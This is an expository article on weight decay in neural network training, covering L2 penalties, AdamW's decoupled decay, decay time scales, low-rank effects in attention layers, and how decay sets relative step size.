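# Weight decay in neural network training: strength, timing and generalization

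## What weight decay does to the weights

At every training step, weight decay multiplies a neural network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes) by a number slightly below one, such as 0.99997. Statisticians used a closely related method long before deep learning to keep models from fitting noise in their data, and textbooks still usually give this as the reason for weight decay. Weight decay also changes how large each training step is relative to the weights, and this effect matters a good deal in modern networks.

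Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises when that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

w ← w − η·∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the step length. In practice, each step uses the gradient on a small random batch of examples, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An epoch is one pass through all the training examples.

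A network overfits when its test loss, measured on examples kept out of training, rises while its training loss still falls. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, a chapter of an online textbook, trains a linear model with 200 weights on 300 examples whose labels contain random noise. Even the true weights would have a loss of 0.5, because nothing can predict the noise. Without weight decay, the training loss falls to 0.2 or 0.3 after 50 epochs, so the model has memorized some of the noise. The test loss is 0.8 to 1.0 after two or three epochs, but by epoch 50 it has typically climbed to between 1.1 and 1.9. With weight decay, it settles at roughly 0.75 to 1.05. Stopping the model without decay at its best epoch works about as well, so the main benefit of weight decay in this case is not having to find that epoch.

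The fresh examples in that experiment came from the same source as the training examples, which makes them in-distribution (ID) test data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) test data differ systematically from the training data. The same chapter uses two thermometers side by side to show how much results on the two kinds of test can differ. A linear model multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results. The weights (1, 1) and (501, −499) give identical outputs when the thermometers agree, and outputs only 5 apart when the first reads a hundredth of a degree higher. But if the first thermometer is in the sun and reads five degrees too high, the first model's output rises by 5 and the second's by 2,505. Small weights seem safer here only because the quantity being predicted does not depend on the difference between the readings. A model meant to detect sunlight on the first thermometer would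 need to use that difference.

### From a penalty to a shrinking step

The traditional route to weight decay goes through the loss. Add to it a term that grows with the weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This term is the L2 penalty, and the decay coefficient λ sets its strength. Its gradient is λw, so gradient descent on the penalized loss takes the step

w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η·∇L(w)

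Each update first shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ and then takes the ordinary gradient step. A weight that does not affect the loss decays exponentially towards zero. For any other weight, the gradient step can cancel or exceed the shrinkage, so the weight norm ‖w‖ may well grow during training even with weight decay.

Statisticians call the penalized fit ridge regression or Tikhonov regularization. *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay* (Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes, 2020) traces the idea to Tikhonov in 1943 and its use in neural networks to at least 1987. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) offers an explanation of why weight decay helps a network.

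Krogh and Hertz began with a linear network that has more weights than training examples, so many different weight vectors fit the examples perfectly. The gradient always lies in the space that the training inputs span, so gradient descent never changes the part of the starting weights perpendicular to that space. This part, left over from random initialization, has no effect on training error but adds error on new examples. Weight decay removes it exponentially, and a very small λ leaves the smallest weight vector that fits the data. Krogh and Hertz also showed that weight decay helps when the labels are noisy. The best λ in their setting equals the variance of the noise divided by the average squared size of the true weights, so it increases with the noise.

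Krogh and Hertz tested weight decay on NetTalk, the task of turning English spelling into speech sounds, with a network of about 8,400 weights. They trained it on 400 to 5,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others drawn at random from the same database, so the test data were in-distribution. A λ of 0.00008 clearly lowered the squared error, while the share of wrong sounds improved less. Their proof is exact only for linear networks. For networks with hidden layers, they had an approximation that is valid close to a solution. They conceded that the solution with the smallest weights need not be the best one, but preferred it because it is simpler.

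### Adam, AdamW and Muon

Developers usually train large language models with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages, m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by −η·m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in length for weights with large and small gradients.

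If the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. Suppose two weights are the same size, but one typically has gradients of 1 and the other 0.01, and the penalty's gradient is small compared with both. The penalty then pulls the first weight towards zero by about ηλw per step and the second by about 100ηλw. How strongly a weight shrinks therefore depends on the size of its gradients, which is not an intended effect of the penalty.

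No choice of λ repairs this, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved. For the penalty and the direct shrinkage to produce the same steps at every w, the optimizer would have to rescale all gradients by one common number. SGD does that and Adam does not. Their remedy, AdamW, leaves the penalty out of the loss and shrinks the weights separately, which is decoupled weight decay:

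w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·m/(√v + ε)

Loshchilov and Hutter compared the two versions on image classification. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Adam with its best L2 penalty did no better than Adam with no penalty. At Adam's default learning rate, AdamW cut the test error by a relative 15%, and by the same proportion on a shrunken version of the larger ImageNet.

Bjorck and colleagues agree that decoupling helps but explain it differently. They worked on German-to-English translation and Atari games, and built a version of Adam that still rescales the penalty's gradient but keeps separate running averages for it. It performed on par with AdamW. They argue that the uneven rescaling is harmless and that the harm comes from shared averages, in which the penalty's gradient can outweigh the gradient of the actual loss. They also found that an L2 penalty with a well-tuned λ performed as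 well as decoupled decay, which leaves easier tuning as the main advantage of decoupling. How much decoupling helps therefore seems to depend on the task, and the 15% figure comes from image classifiers.

Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps a running sum of the gradients for each weight matrix. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes how Muon then sets all the singular values of this sum (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) to one, so that the update has nearly the same size regardless of the gradient's size. PyTorch's *Muon* combines this with decoupled decay and handles only the matrices of the hidden layers, leaving biases and embeddings to an optimizer such as AdamW.

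### How fast the weights shrink

After t steps at a constant learning rate η, decay alone would multiply the starting weights by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. This factor is very close to exp(−ηλt), and it falls to about 37% after 1/(ηλ) steps, the natural unit of time for decay. If the learning rate varies, the factor becomes exp(−Σηλ), with the sum taken over all steps.

Once an update has been added to the weights, weight decay shrinks it in the same way. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, showed that AdamW's weights are therefore an exponential moving average of past updates. An update made one time scale (1/(ηλ) steps) ago counts for 37% as much as a new one, and an update made five time scales ago counts for less than 1% as much. The current weights therefore average over roughly the last 1/(ηλ)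 steps.

In language-model training λ is typically 0.1, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025). With η = 0.0003, that gives a time scale of about 33,000 steps, so decay alone would shrink the starting weights by only about 1% over 320 steps. A short run of 320 steps with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.3 has a time scale of about 333 steps. The sum Σηλ is then 0.96, and decay alone would shrink the starting weights to about 38% of their original size. The time scales of the two settings differ by a factor of 100, although their values of λ differ only by a factor of three.

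Most training runs lower the learning rate η over time, which also reduces the shrinkage per step even though λ stays constant. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) examines this side effect. At λ = 0.1, 100,000 steps with η held at 0.0003 shrink the starting weights to 5% of their original size. If η instead falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over the same steps, the sum of the learning rates is halved and the weights shrink only to 22%.

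The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. It also depends on the software, because packages define λ differently. In the paper that introduced AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction λ, scaled by the learning-rate schedule but not by the base learning rate. PyTorch's *AdamW* multiplies λ by the learning rate, which gives the factor 1 − ηλ in the formulas above. Its defaults are λ = 0.01 and η = 0.001. MosaicML's *DecoupledAdamW* follows the original paper more closely and has a default λ of 0.00001. Both defaults produce the same shrinkage, one part in 100,000 per step, although the λ values differ by a factor of 1,000. Copying λ = 0.1 from a PyTorch recipe into the MosaicML optimizer would remove a tenth of every weight at each step at the full learning rate. After 50 such steps, decay alone would reduce the weights to about half a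 percent of their starting values.

In PyTorch's Adam, the "weight_decay" option adds an L2 penalty to the gradient unless the user sets a separate flag that turns the optimizer into AdamW. Default values of λ for AdamW also differ between libraries. The default is 0.01 in PyTorch, 0.004 in Keras and 0.0001 in Optax, a library for the JAX framework that multiplies λ by the learning rate as PyTorch does. Readers therefore can't tell which λ a paper used from "AdamW with default weight decay" unless it also names the library.

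Weight decay usually doesn't apply to every parameter. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, are the classic exemption. Dive into Deep Learning explains that the bias in a linear model only shifts the average output to the right level, so shrinking it would pull all predictions towards zero without making the model less sensitive to its inputs. Wang and Aitchison exempted normalization layers, which bring a network's internal signals to a standard size. Optax provides a mask for switching decay off for individual parameters. These exemptions are a convention and not part of the definition of weight decay, and in 1991 Krogh and Hertz penalized every free parameter in the network.

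Whether weight decay helps thus depends on its strength, its timing and the test data. The product ηλ, together with the length of the run, is a better guide to how strong the decay should be than λ alone. A run can also apply decay for only a limited window of training. The textbook example and the NetTalk and CIFAR-10 experiments all used in-distribution test data, and a setting that lowers the test loss there may have a quite different effect on data from another source.

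## How smaller weights can give a simpler function

An L2 penalty is computed from a network's weights, but it can affect performance on new data only by changing the function the network computes. Many weight settings can compute the same function, and the one with the smallest norm gives that function's minimum penalty. Training on the penalized loss balances this minimum against the fit to the data. Which functions have a low minimum penalty depends on how the network combines its weights.

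A linear model is the easiest case. Suppose the inputs average zero and vary independently along a few directions. Let s be the variance of the data in one direction, and w* the weight that fits the data best there. Up to a constant, that direction contributes

(s/2)(w − w*)² + (λ/2)w²

to the penalized loss. The derivative, s(w − w*) + λw, is zero at

w = w*·s/(s + λ)

With λ = 0.1, weight decay leaves 91% of the best-fitting weight in a direction with variance 1, but only 9% in a direction with variance 0.01. Changing the weight in a low-variance direction hardly affects the loss, so even a weak penalty can shrink it a lot.

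In the two-thermometer example, the weights (501, −499) equal (1, 1) plus 500 times (1, −1). The second part multiplies the difference between the readings, which hardly varies while the thermometers agree. If the variance is 0.01 in that direction and 1 in the direction of (1, 1), weight decay with λ = 0.1 cuts the 500 to about 45 but shrinks (1, 1) by only about a tenth. The function becomes much less sensitive to a difference about which the training data contain little information. But no weight reaches zero, so the model still uses every direction a little.

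### Weights that multiply each other

Now let the model store the weight w as a product of two weights, a and b. It can compute exactly the same functions as before, but their prices change. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have the product 1, yet a² + b² is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. Since (|a| − |b|)² is never negative, a² + b² is at least 2|ab|, and the two are equal when |a| = |b|. The cheapest way to reach the product w therefore costs

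(λ/2)(a² + b²) = λ|w|

An L2 penalty on the factors thus acts as an L1 penalty on their product w, so it grows with |w| rather than w².

Suppose the data have variance 1 and the best-fitting weight is a positive target t. A single weight settles at t/(1 + λ). The product settles at t − λ if t > λ, and at 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.1 and a target of 2, the single weight ends at 1.82 and the product at 1.9. With a target of 0.05, the single weight ends at 0.045 and the product at exactly 0. The product form therefore shrinks the large effect less and removes the small one.

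The exact zero results from how the forces on the weights change near zero. There, the data push a single weight w upwards with a constant force of 0.05, while the pull of decay, λw, weakens as w shrinks, so w settles above zero. In the product, the data push a upwards with a force of 0.05 times b, because changing a changes the product in proportion to b. Decay pulls a down with a force of 0.1 times a. If a and b are equal, decay is twice as strong as the data however small the factors become, so both factors shrink towards zero.

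The effect is stronger with more factors. With L factors, the smallest penalty that gives a product w is (λL/2)|w|^(2/L). With ten factors, the penalty for a product of 2 is only about twice the penalty for a product of 0.05, although the product is 40 times as large. When there are many factors, the penalty therefore depends mostly on whether w is zero.

Ordinary networks contain such products too. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, so the lowest penalty for the neuron is λ times the product of the norms of its incoming and outgoing weights. Decay can therefore remove whole neurons that contribute little. A network can also become simpler when the incoming weights of many neurons line up in the same few directions,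 which researchers call condensation.

### Low rank in attention layers

The same argument works for matrices, with singular values in place of single weights. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so a low-rank matrix maps most directions of its input to zero. If a matrix W is the product ABᵀ, then (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2 is at least the sum of W's singular values, called the nuclear norm, with equality when AᵀA = BᵀB. An L2 penalty on A and B therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the singular values of W and can push the small ones to zero.

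Transformers, the networks behind large language models, contain many such products. In an attention layer, each token (a piece of text, often a word or part of one) receives information from other tokens. The product of a query matrix and a key matrix determines how strongly one token attends to another, and the product of a value matrix and a projection matrix determines what information moves between them. The individual matrices affect the result only through these two products.

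In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) showed that the scalar result above holds for each singular value when training a two-layer linear network whose inputs have variance 1 in every direction. If s is the target singular value, the product of the two matrices learns s − λ, or zero if s is below λ, while a single matrix learns s/(1 + λ). They also proved that, for any differentiable loss, the local minima under an L2 penalty on the factors match those under a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, as long as the product's rank is no higher than the factors allow.

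Training doesn't have to reach a minimum for this to matter. The gradients of the loss change AᵀA and BᵀB by the same amount, so only decay changes the difference AᵀA − BᵀB. Under gradient descent with small steps, decay multiplies the difference by about exp(−2ηλt) over t steps. This is the square of the total shrinkage, the factor by which decay alone would scale the starting weights. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 98% of the difference is left after 320 steps and 14% after 33,000, so a short run at these settings would end long before decay had balanced the factors. The calculation doesn't carry over exactly to AdamW, but the difference also vanished in the AdamW experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues, and it vanished faster for larger λ.

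They then trained transformers with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text. They measured the "pseudo-rank" of each attention product, the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. The pseudo-rank fell clearly as the decay coefficient λ for the attention layers rose, and it was already noticeably lower at the common setting of 0.1 than with no decay. They also varied λ separately for the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. The table gives test perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for nine of their 25 combinations. Lower perplexity is better.

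| | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward λ = 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| Feed-forward λ = 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| Feed-forward λ = 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

The standard errors are mostly 0.02 to 0.03. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that low rank in attention can damage a language model, but the damage in this experiment is small and appears only above the usual strength. For every feed-forward setting, an attention λ of 0.1 gave the best perplexity. Feed-forward decay mattered more than attention decay. With attention λ at 0.1, raising the feed-forward λ from 0 to 0.25 lowered the loss by 0.034 nats (the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). With feed-forward λ at 0.25, raising the attention λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered the loss by only about 0.01 nats. The larger benefit therefore came from the feed-forward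 layers, where the argument about attention products doesn't apply. Even in the attention layers, decay changes more than rank, so we can't conclude from the table that lower rank caused the gains.

At the usual strength, weight decay has a weaker effect on rank in newer, larger models. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models on 20 tokens per parameter. With λ = 0.1, both attention products stayed near full rank. With λ = 1.0, the rank of the query-key product fell by about half, while the value-projection product stayed near full rank. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product barely changed for λ up to 1.0 and collapsed above it, and performance dropped sharply at the same point. The 125-million-parameter models were trained on different data and on 80 tokens per parameter,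 so λ = 0.1 may not have produced the same total shrinkage in both experiments.

Han and colleagues also found that models with stronger decay in pretraining learned new tasks better afterwards. They conjecture that a low-rank query-key product keeps a model from fitting noise in its pretraining data. This is plausible, but stronger decay also made information in the models' internal signals easier to read out and narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. Their experiments don't separate the effect of rank from the effects of these changes.

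### What rank measures, and where it comes from

Trained matrices almost never have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers use softer measures than the strict rank. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are scaled to sum to 1. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a strict rank of 100, a stable rank of about 2 and an effective rank of about 88. Another measure counts the directions needed to reach 95% of the sum of the singular values, which is 95 for this matrix. Because these measures can differ so much, a claim that weight decay "lowers the rank" is hard to interpret unless the measure is specified.

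Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, preferred effective rank because they could reduce a trained matrix to that rank without much loss of quality, while reducing it further did sharp damage. Stable rank doesn't locate this threshold, because one dominant singular value can make stable rank low even when the network still uses many other directions.

Their paper also shows that ordinary decay alone leaves a matrix's strict, stable and effective rank unchanged, because multiplying the matrix by 1 − ηλ shrinks all its singular values by the same proportion. Their alternative, spectral weight decay, subtracts about ηλ from every singular value, so the small ones reach zero first. In a language model with 257 million parameters, a coefficient of 0.7 cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, and raised the validation loss by 1.1%.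 With 500 million parameters, they could compress a model by a factor of 1.89 after spectral decay while raising the loss by at most 4%, compared with a factor of 1.14 after ordinary decay.

They also tested whether low rank limits memorization. They trained networks on 3,000 handwritten digits, with up to 60% of the labels replaced at random, and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test digits. At 60% noise, spectral decay beat ordinary decay by up to 17.8 percentage points. The gain on four text-classification tasks was at most 4.6 points. This is better evidence than the perplexity table that lowering rank controls complexity, because the two penalties differ mainly in how they treat small singular values. However, the labels were very noisy, and the larger gain was on a small data set.

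If ordinary decay does not change the rank of a matrix, a low rank outside attention must come from decay and the gradients together. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) starts its explanation with the gradient of a single example. For a fully connected layer, this gradient is a column of error signals times a row of inputs, so it has rank one, and the gradient of a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Decay shrinks the contribution of older updates, so for large n the weight matrix is close to a weighted sum of the last n gradients, which has rank at most nB.

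Once the norm of the matrix has settled, it is therefore within a relative distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

B·ln(2/ε)/(ηλ)

for a fully connected layer. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay should all lower the rank, and without decay the argument gives no limit. Galanti and colleagues saw this pattern in image classifiers. When λ was zero, the batch size hardly affected the rank. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) describes a similar result for networks trained to predict numbers in a data set called SGEMM, where the low-rank bias appeared at λ = 0.001 but not at 0.0001 or below.

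The formula gives a loose upper limit. In one test, Galanti and colleagues used layers 10,000 neurons wide, batches of 6 and a shrinkage of 0.16% per step. For ε = 0.3, the limit is about 7,100 directions, which is not a low rank even for layers that wide. For a language model with 500,000 tokens per batch and a time scale of 33,000 steps, the limit exceeds ten billion, which is useless because the matrices have only thousands of rows. AdamW's rescaling of the gradient can also raise the rank of an update.

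Galanti and colleagues found that low rank had only a marginal effect on generalization. Among image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, those trained with smaller batches had lower ranks and better test accuracy. But batch size also changes the noise in training, so the lower rank may not have caused the better accuracy.

*Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) cites a theorem that stronger L2 decay lowers stable ranks, and that every matrix in a deep linear network ends at rank one. The rank-one claim can't hold for every task, because the two-layer linear network above, with targets of 2 and 1 and λ = 0.1, has a stable solution that keeps both singular values, at 1.9 and 0.9.

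### Norm, rank and description length

Norm, rank and description length (the number of bits needed to specify a function) are different measures of complexity. A 1,000-by-1,000 identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has the highest possible rank but takes one short sentence to describe. Multiplying a column of 1,000 random numbers by a row of 1,000 others gives a matrix of rank one, but describing it requires listing about 2,000 numbers. Multiplying either matrix by 10 makes its norm ten times larger, leaves its rank unchanged and adds almost nothing to its description.

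Theorists have tried to show that a small norm still implies a simple function. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) notes, in a review of earlier work, that the functions a deep fully connected network can represent with a small L2 norm are roughly those with low rank, in a sense of rank that extends to nonlinear functions. This fits the ten-factor example, where the penalty depended mainly on whether a product was zero.

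Jacot's own result relates residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, to circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Jacot measures a network's complexity by a weighted sum of the absolute values of its weights, where a weight counts for more if the output is more sensitive to it. If this sum is R, one can remove all but roughly R²/ε² of the connections and change the output by no more than about ε, however large the network is. One can then convert the pruned network into a circuit of similar size. Jacot also converts circuits into residual networks and bounds the complexity of those networks.

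There is a gap between the two bounds, so minimizing R guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 gates are enough, the resulting circuit could have up to about a million. R also differs from the L2 norm that weight decay acts on, and Jacot leaves open whether gradient descent would find the minimum.

A more direct link to weight decay comes from Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat studied transformers that apply the same layer over and over, so that they can run any program, and whose weights are all multiples of a fixed step δ. For large K, the smallest squared norm at which such a network can compute the function approaches

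δ²·K/log₂K

Because weights are multiples of a fixed step δ, each nonzero weight adds at least δ² to the squared norm, so a small norm means few nonzero weights. Describing a network with N nonzero weights takes roughly N·log₂N bits, mostly to record the positions of those weights. Conversely, Musat built networks that store a program in the pattern of their nonzero weights. By this formula, a program of a million bits needs about 50,000 nonzero weights of size δ.

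This makes the old intuition about small weights precise, but we can infer little from it about actual training. Musat points out that the theorem covers only the network with the smallest possible norm, not the one that training finds. Random small weights also don't behave like random short programs. In very wide networks of this type, they give either a large total norm or, almost always, a network that never outputs anything. The theorem also relies on the smallest weight size δ, but weight decay shrinks weights continuously, and a thousand tiny weights can have a smaller norm than a single large one.

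### Why the norm is a poor predictor

A generalization bound limits how far the test error can exceed the training error. This limit usually grows with the network's complexity and falls with the number of training examples. For networks that fit their training data perfectly, Musat's version limits the test error to about the network's description length divided by the number of examples. A network with 10,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size takes about 133,000 bits to describe, so even ignoring a further term, the bound gives no useful limit until there are more than 133,000 examples.

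Other bounds multiply the norms of all the layers, so small overestimates compound quickly. If the estimate for each of ten layers is too large by a factor of two, the result is 1,024 times too large. Jacot describes existing norm-based bounds as very loose in practice and considers the reason unclear.

Norms don't reliably rank networks by how well they generalize either, which even a loose bound could do. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a thesis, concludes from earlier studies that norm-based bounds don't seem to explain the success of practical systems. Golatkar and colleagues found networks with larger norms that generalized better. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026), Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin argue that one has to follow the training path as well as measure its endpoint.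 In their analysis of gradient descent with weight decay, part of the test error comes from how much the learned function varies between training points. Their guarantee that this part shrinks requires training to stay near a good fit for long enough.

Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022), in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*, offer a reason why the weight norm alone doesn't determine how well a network generalizes. For a fully connected layer, replacing a training example with a similar test example has the same effect as keeping the training example and changing the weights slightly. This equivalent change is larger when the weights are larger. How much it raises the loss also depends on sharpness, meaning how steeply the training loss rises as the weights move away from the solution. The gap between test and training loss depends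 on the product of the sharpness and the size of the equivalent change, so a network with large weights can generalize well if its loss is flat enough.

In experiments by Feng and colleagues, changing the learning rate or batch size left the norm roughly constant, while changing the weight decay or the size of the starting weights changed it considerably. Training with several processors that each kept their own copy of the network led to flatter solutions and better generalization at the same norm. Their derivation assumes that training and test data come from the same source, so it does not directly apply to out-of-distribution data.

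When normalization follows a layer, the size of that layer's weights has practically no effect on the network's output, because the normalization cancels any rescaling. Multiplying the weights by 10 makes their L2 penalty 100 times larger, and dividing them by 10 makes it 100 times smaller, but the function stays practically the same. The layer can therefore compute any of its possible functions with almost no penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor one function over another. Decay still matters in these layers because it shrinks the weights, and the same update changes the direction of a small weight vector more than that of a large one.

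## How weight decay changes the size of training steps

Many researchers now think that weight decay helps modern networks mainly by changing the pace of training, and much less by favoring simple functions. On this view, the weight norm matters because it determines how much each update changes the direction of the weights. The reasoning is clearest for normalized layers, where only that direction matters.

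### Why only the relative step size matters

A weight matrix w is scale-invariant if the loss at kw equals the loss at w for every positive number k. The gradient is then at right angles to w, because moving along w only rescales the weights, which doesn't change the loss. The gradient also shrinks as the weights grow. At 2w it is half as large as at w, because the same small step turns the larger weights by only half the angle and so changes the loss by half as much.

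Since only the direction of w affects the output, the learning speed depends on the angle by which each update turns w. For small updates, this angle in radians is about the relative step size, which is the length of the update divided by the weight norm. An update of length 0.3 turns weights with a norm of 30 by about 0.01 radians, and weights with a norm of 60 by about 0.005. Adam's updates have roughly the same length regardless of gradient size, so doubling the norm halves the relative step size. Under plain SGD, doubling the norm also halves the gradient, so the relative step size falls to a quarter.

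Write ηc for the length of an update, where η is the learning rate and c is the length before the learning rate scales it. If the update is at right angles to w, it adds η²c² to the squared norm, by Pythagoras's theorem. Without weight decay the weights therefore keep growing and the relative steps keep shrinking, even at a constant learning rate. With a decay coefficient λ, one step changes the squared norm to

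(1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²c²

Because ηλ is tiny, decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² and the update adds η²c². The two cancel when

‖w‖² = ηc²/(2λ)

At this equilibrium, the relative step size ηc/‖w‖ equals

√(2ηλ)

The relative step size at equilibrium is √(2ηλ), which doesn't depend on the length c or the starting norm. The value is the same under plain SGD, even though c itself then depends on the norm.

For a matrix with a million weights, c = 1,000 corresponds to a typical change of η per weight. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, each update has length 0.3, the norm settles at about 39, and each step turns the weights by about 0.0077 radians, or 0.44 degrees. If decay then stops and the learning rate stays the same, the norm reaches about 102 after another 100,000 steps. By then the relative step size has fallen to 0.0029, a little over a third of its equilibrium value.

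The gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium shrinks to 37% of its initial size in 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is about 17,000 steps in this example. A run of 320 steps would close only 2% of the gap, so the size of its relative steps would depend mostly on the starting norm. Because the norm changes slowly, a period of weight decay can keep affecting the step size after it ends.

### Rotation in real networks

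Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived such equilibria for AdamW, SGD with momentum and other optimizers. They modeled training as a random walk in which noise dominates the gradient. Momentum, the running average of past gradients, makes each AdamW update shorter, but successive updates point in similar directions and add up. With the usual averaging factor of 0.9, the equilibrium norm stays the same and the turn per step falls to 23% of √(2ηλ), or about 0.0018 radians in the example. The rotation they measured in the scale-invariant layers of an image classifier and a modified GPT-2 language model settled at the predicted values, even though real training is not a random walk.

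Because c drops out, AdamW turns all such layers at about the same rate, unlike Adam with an L2 penalty. Kosson and colleagues found that when they trained an image classifier using Adam with an L2 penalty, its layers turned at rates that differed by a factor of up to about 30. Forcing the layers to turn equally fast roughly closed the accuracy gap of half a percentage point between Adam and AdamW. Uneven turning is therefore a third explanation for AdamW's advantage, besides the uneven shrinkage and the shared averages. It has some direct support, since networks did worse when Kosson and colleagues made some neurons turn faster than others, even after they retuned the settings.

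The formula suggests that doubling η and halving λ doubles the weight norm and changes little else. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this with AdamW on a language model in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. Runs with (η, λ) set to (0.002, 0.2) and (0.004, 0.1) had nearly identical training losses, and the query and key matrices they examined had about twice the norm in the second run.

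Raising the learning rate η and lowering the decay coefficient λ to keep ηλ fixed, or the reverse, works only within a limited range. Biases usually have no decay, so their step size depends on η alone. Kosson and colleagues held ηλ at 0.0005 in a small image classifier and varied η and λ widely. Accuracy varied quite a bit, because a very low η almost froze the biases and a very high η moved them too fast. So λ also sets how fast the weights learn relative to the biases.

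### Three mechanisms in image classifiers

Twan van Laarhoven argued in 2017 that an L2 penalty on a normalized layer changes the effective learning rate and cannot act as an ordinary regularizer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Weight decay raised the test accuracy of a ResNet32 classifier trained with SGD from 73.6% to 77.7%. Every layer except the last had batch normalization, which standardizes a layer's signals over each batch of examples. Most of the gain came from applying decay to these normalized layers, and applying it only to the last layer made little difference.

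In one experiment, researchers trained a network without weight decay and, after each epoch, rescaled each layer to the norm it had at the same epoch in a run with decay. In normalized layers, rescaling does not change any prediction, so it can affect later training only by changing the size of each step relative to the weights. Rescaling recovered almost all of the gain from weight decay, so relative step size explains nearly all of the gain for this network. Adding decay to the last layer recovered the rest.

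The other two mechanisms concern K-FAC, an optimizer that uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to choose its steps. In its ideal form, K-FAC takes the same relative steps whatever the scale of the weights. Decay still helped in networks without batch normalization. In one comparison, it raised the accuracy of a VGG16 classifier on CIFAR-10 from 83.9% to 89.8%. It also reduced a measure of how sensitive VGG16's outputs were to small changes in the input from 498 to 51. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a real limit on what the network could represent.

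The third mechanism arises when K-FAC trains networks with batch normalization. For stability, K-FAC adds a constant to its curvature estimate. As the weights grow, the curvature shrinks until the constant dominates and the optimizer loses the benefit of the curvature information. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small. So by 2018 there was already evidence that the step-size account holds in common setups but is not a complete explanation.

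### Noise in repeated training, speed in a single pass

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (Andriushchenko, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2023) compares networks that see the same images many times with language models that see most of their text only once. In the 2024 conference version, which lists D'Angelo first, the researchers trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at various learning rates for 250 epochs, then lowered the rate to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalized loss. Yet their test errors differed, and the best results required a large learning rate at the start. The L2 penalty alone can't explain this difference.

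D'Angelo and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay through gradient noise. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the noise becomes weaker as the errors on the training examples shrink. A network that classifies all its training examples correctly can push its loss towards zero by growing its weights, and the noise then almost vanishes. Decay stops this growth and, together with a large learning rate, keeps the loss and therefore the noise from vanishing. They conjecture that the persistent noise steers training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in their weights. Averaging the weights or lowering the learning rate at the end then removes the noise and keeps the benefit.

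Their experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fit this conjecture. As ηλ rose, the sensitivity fell steadily, while the test error first fell and then rose, as expected from a regularizer that can become too strong. However, they did not prove the conjecture, and its formula keeps the L2 penalty and adds the effect of noise to it.

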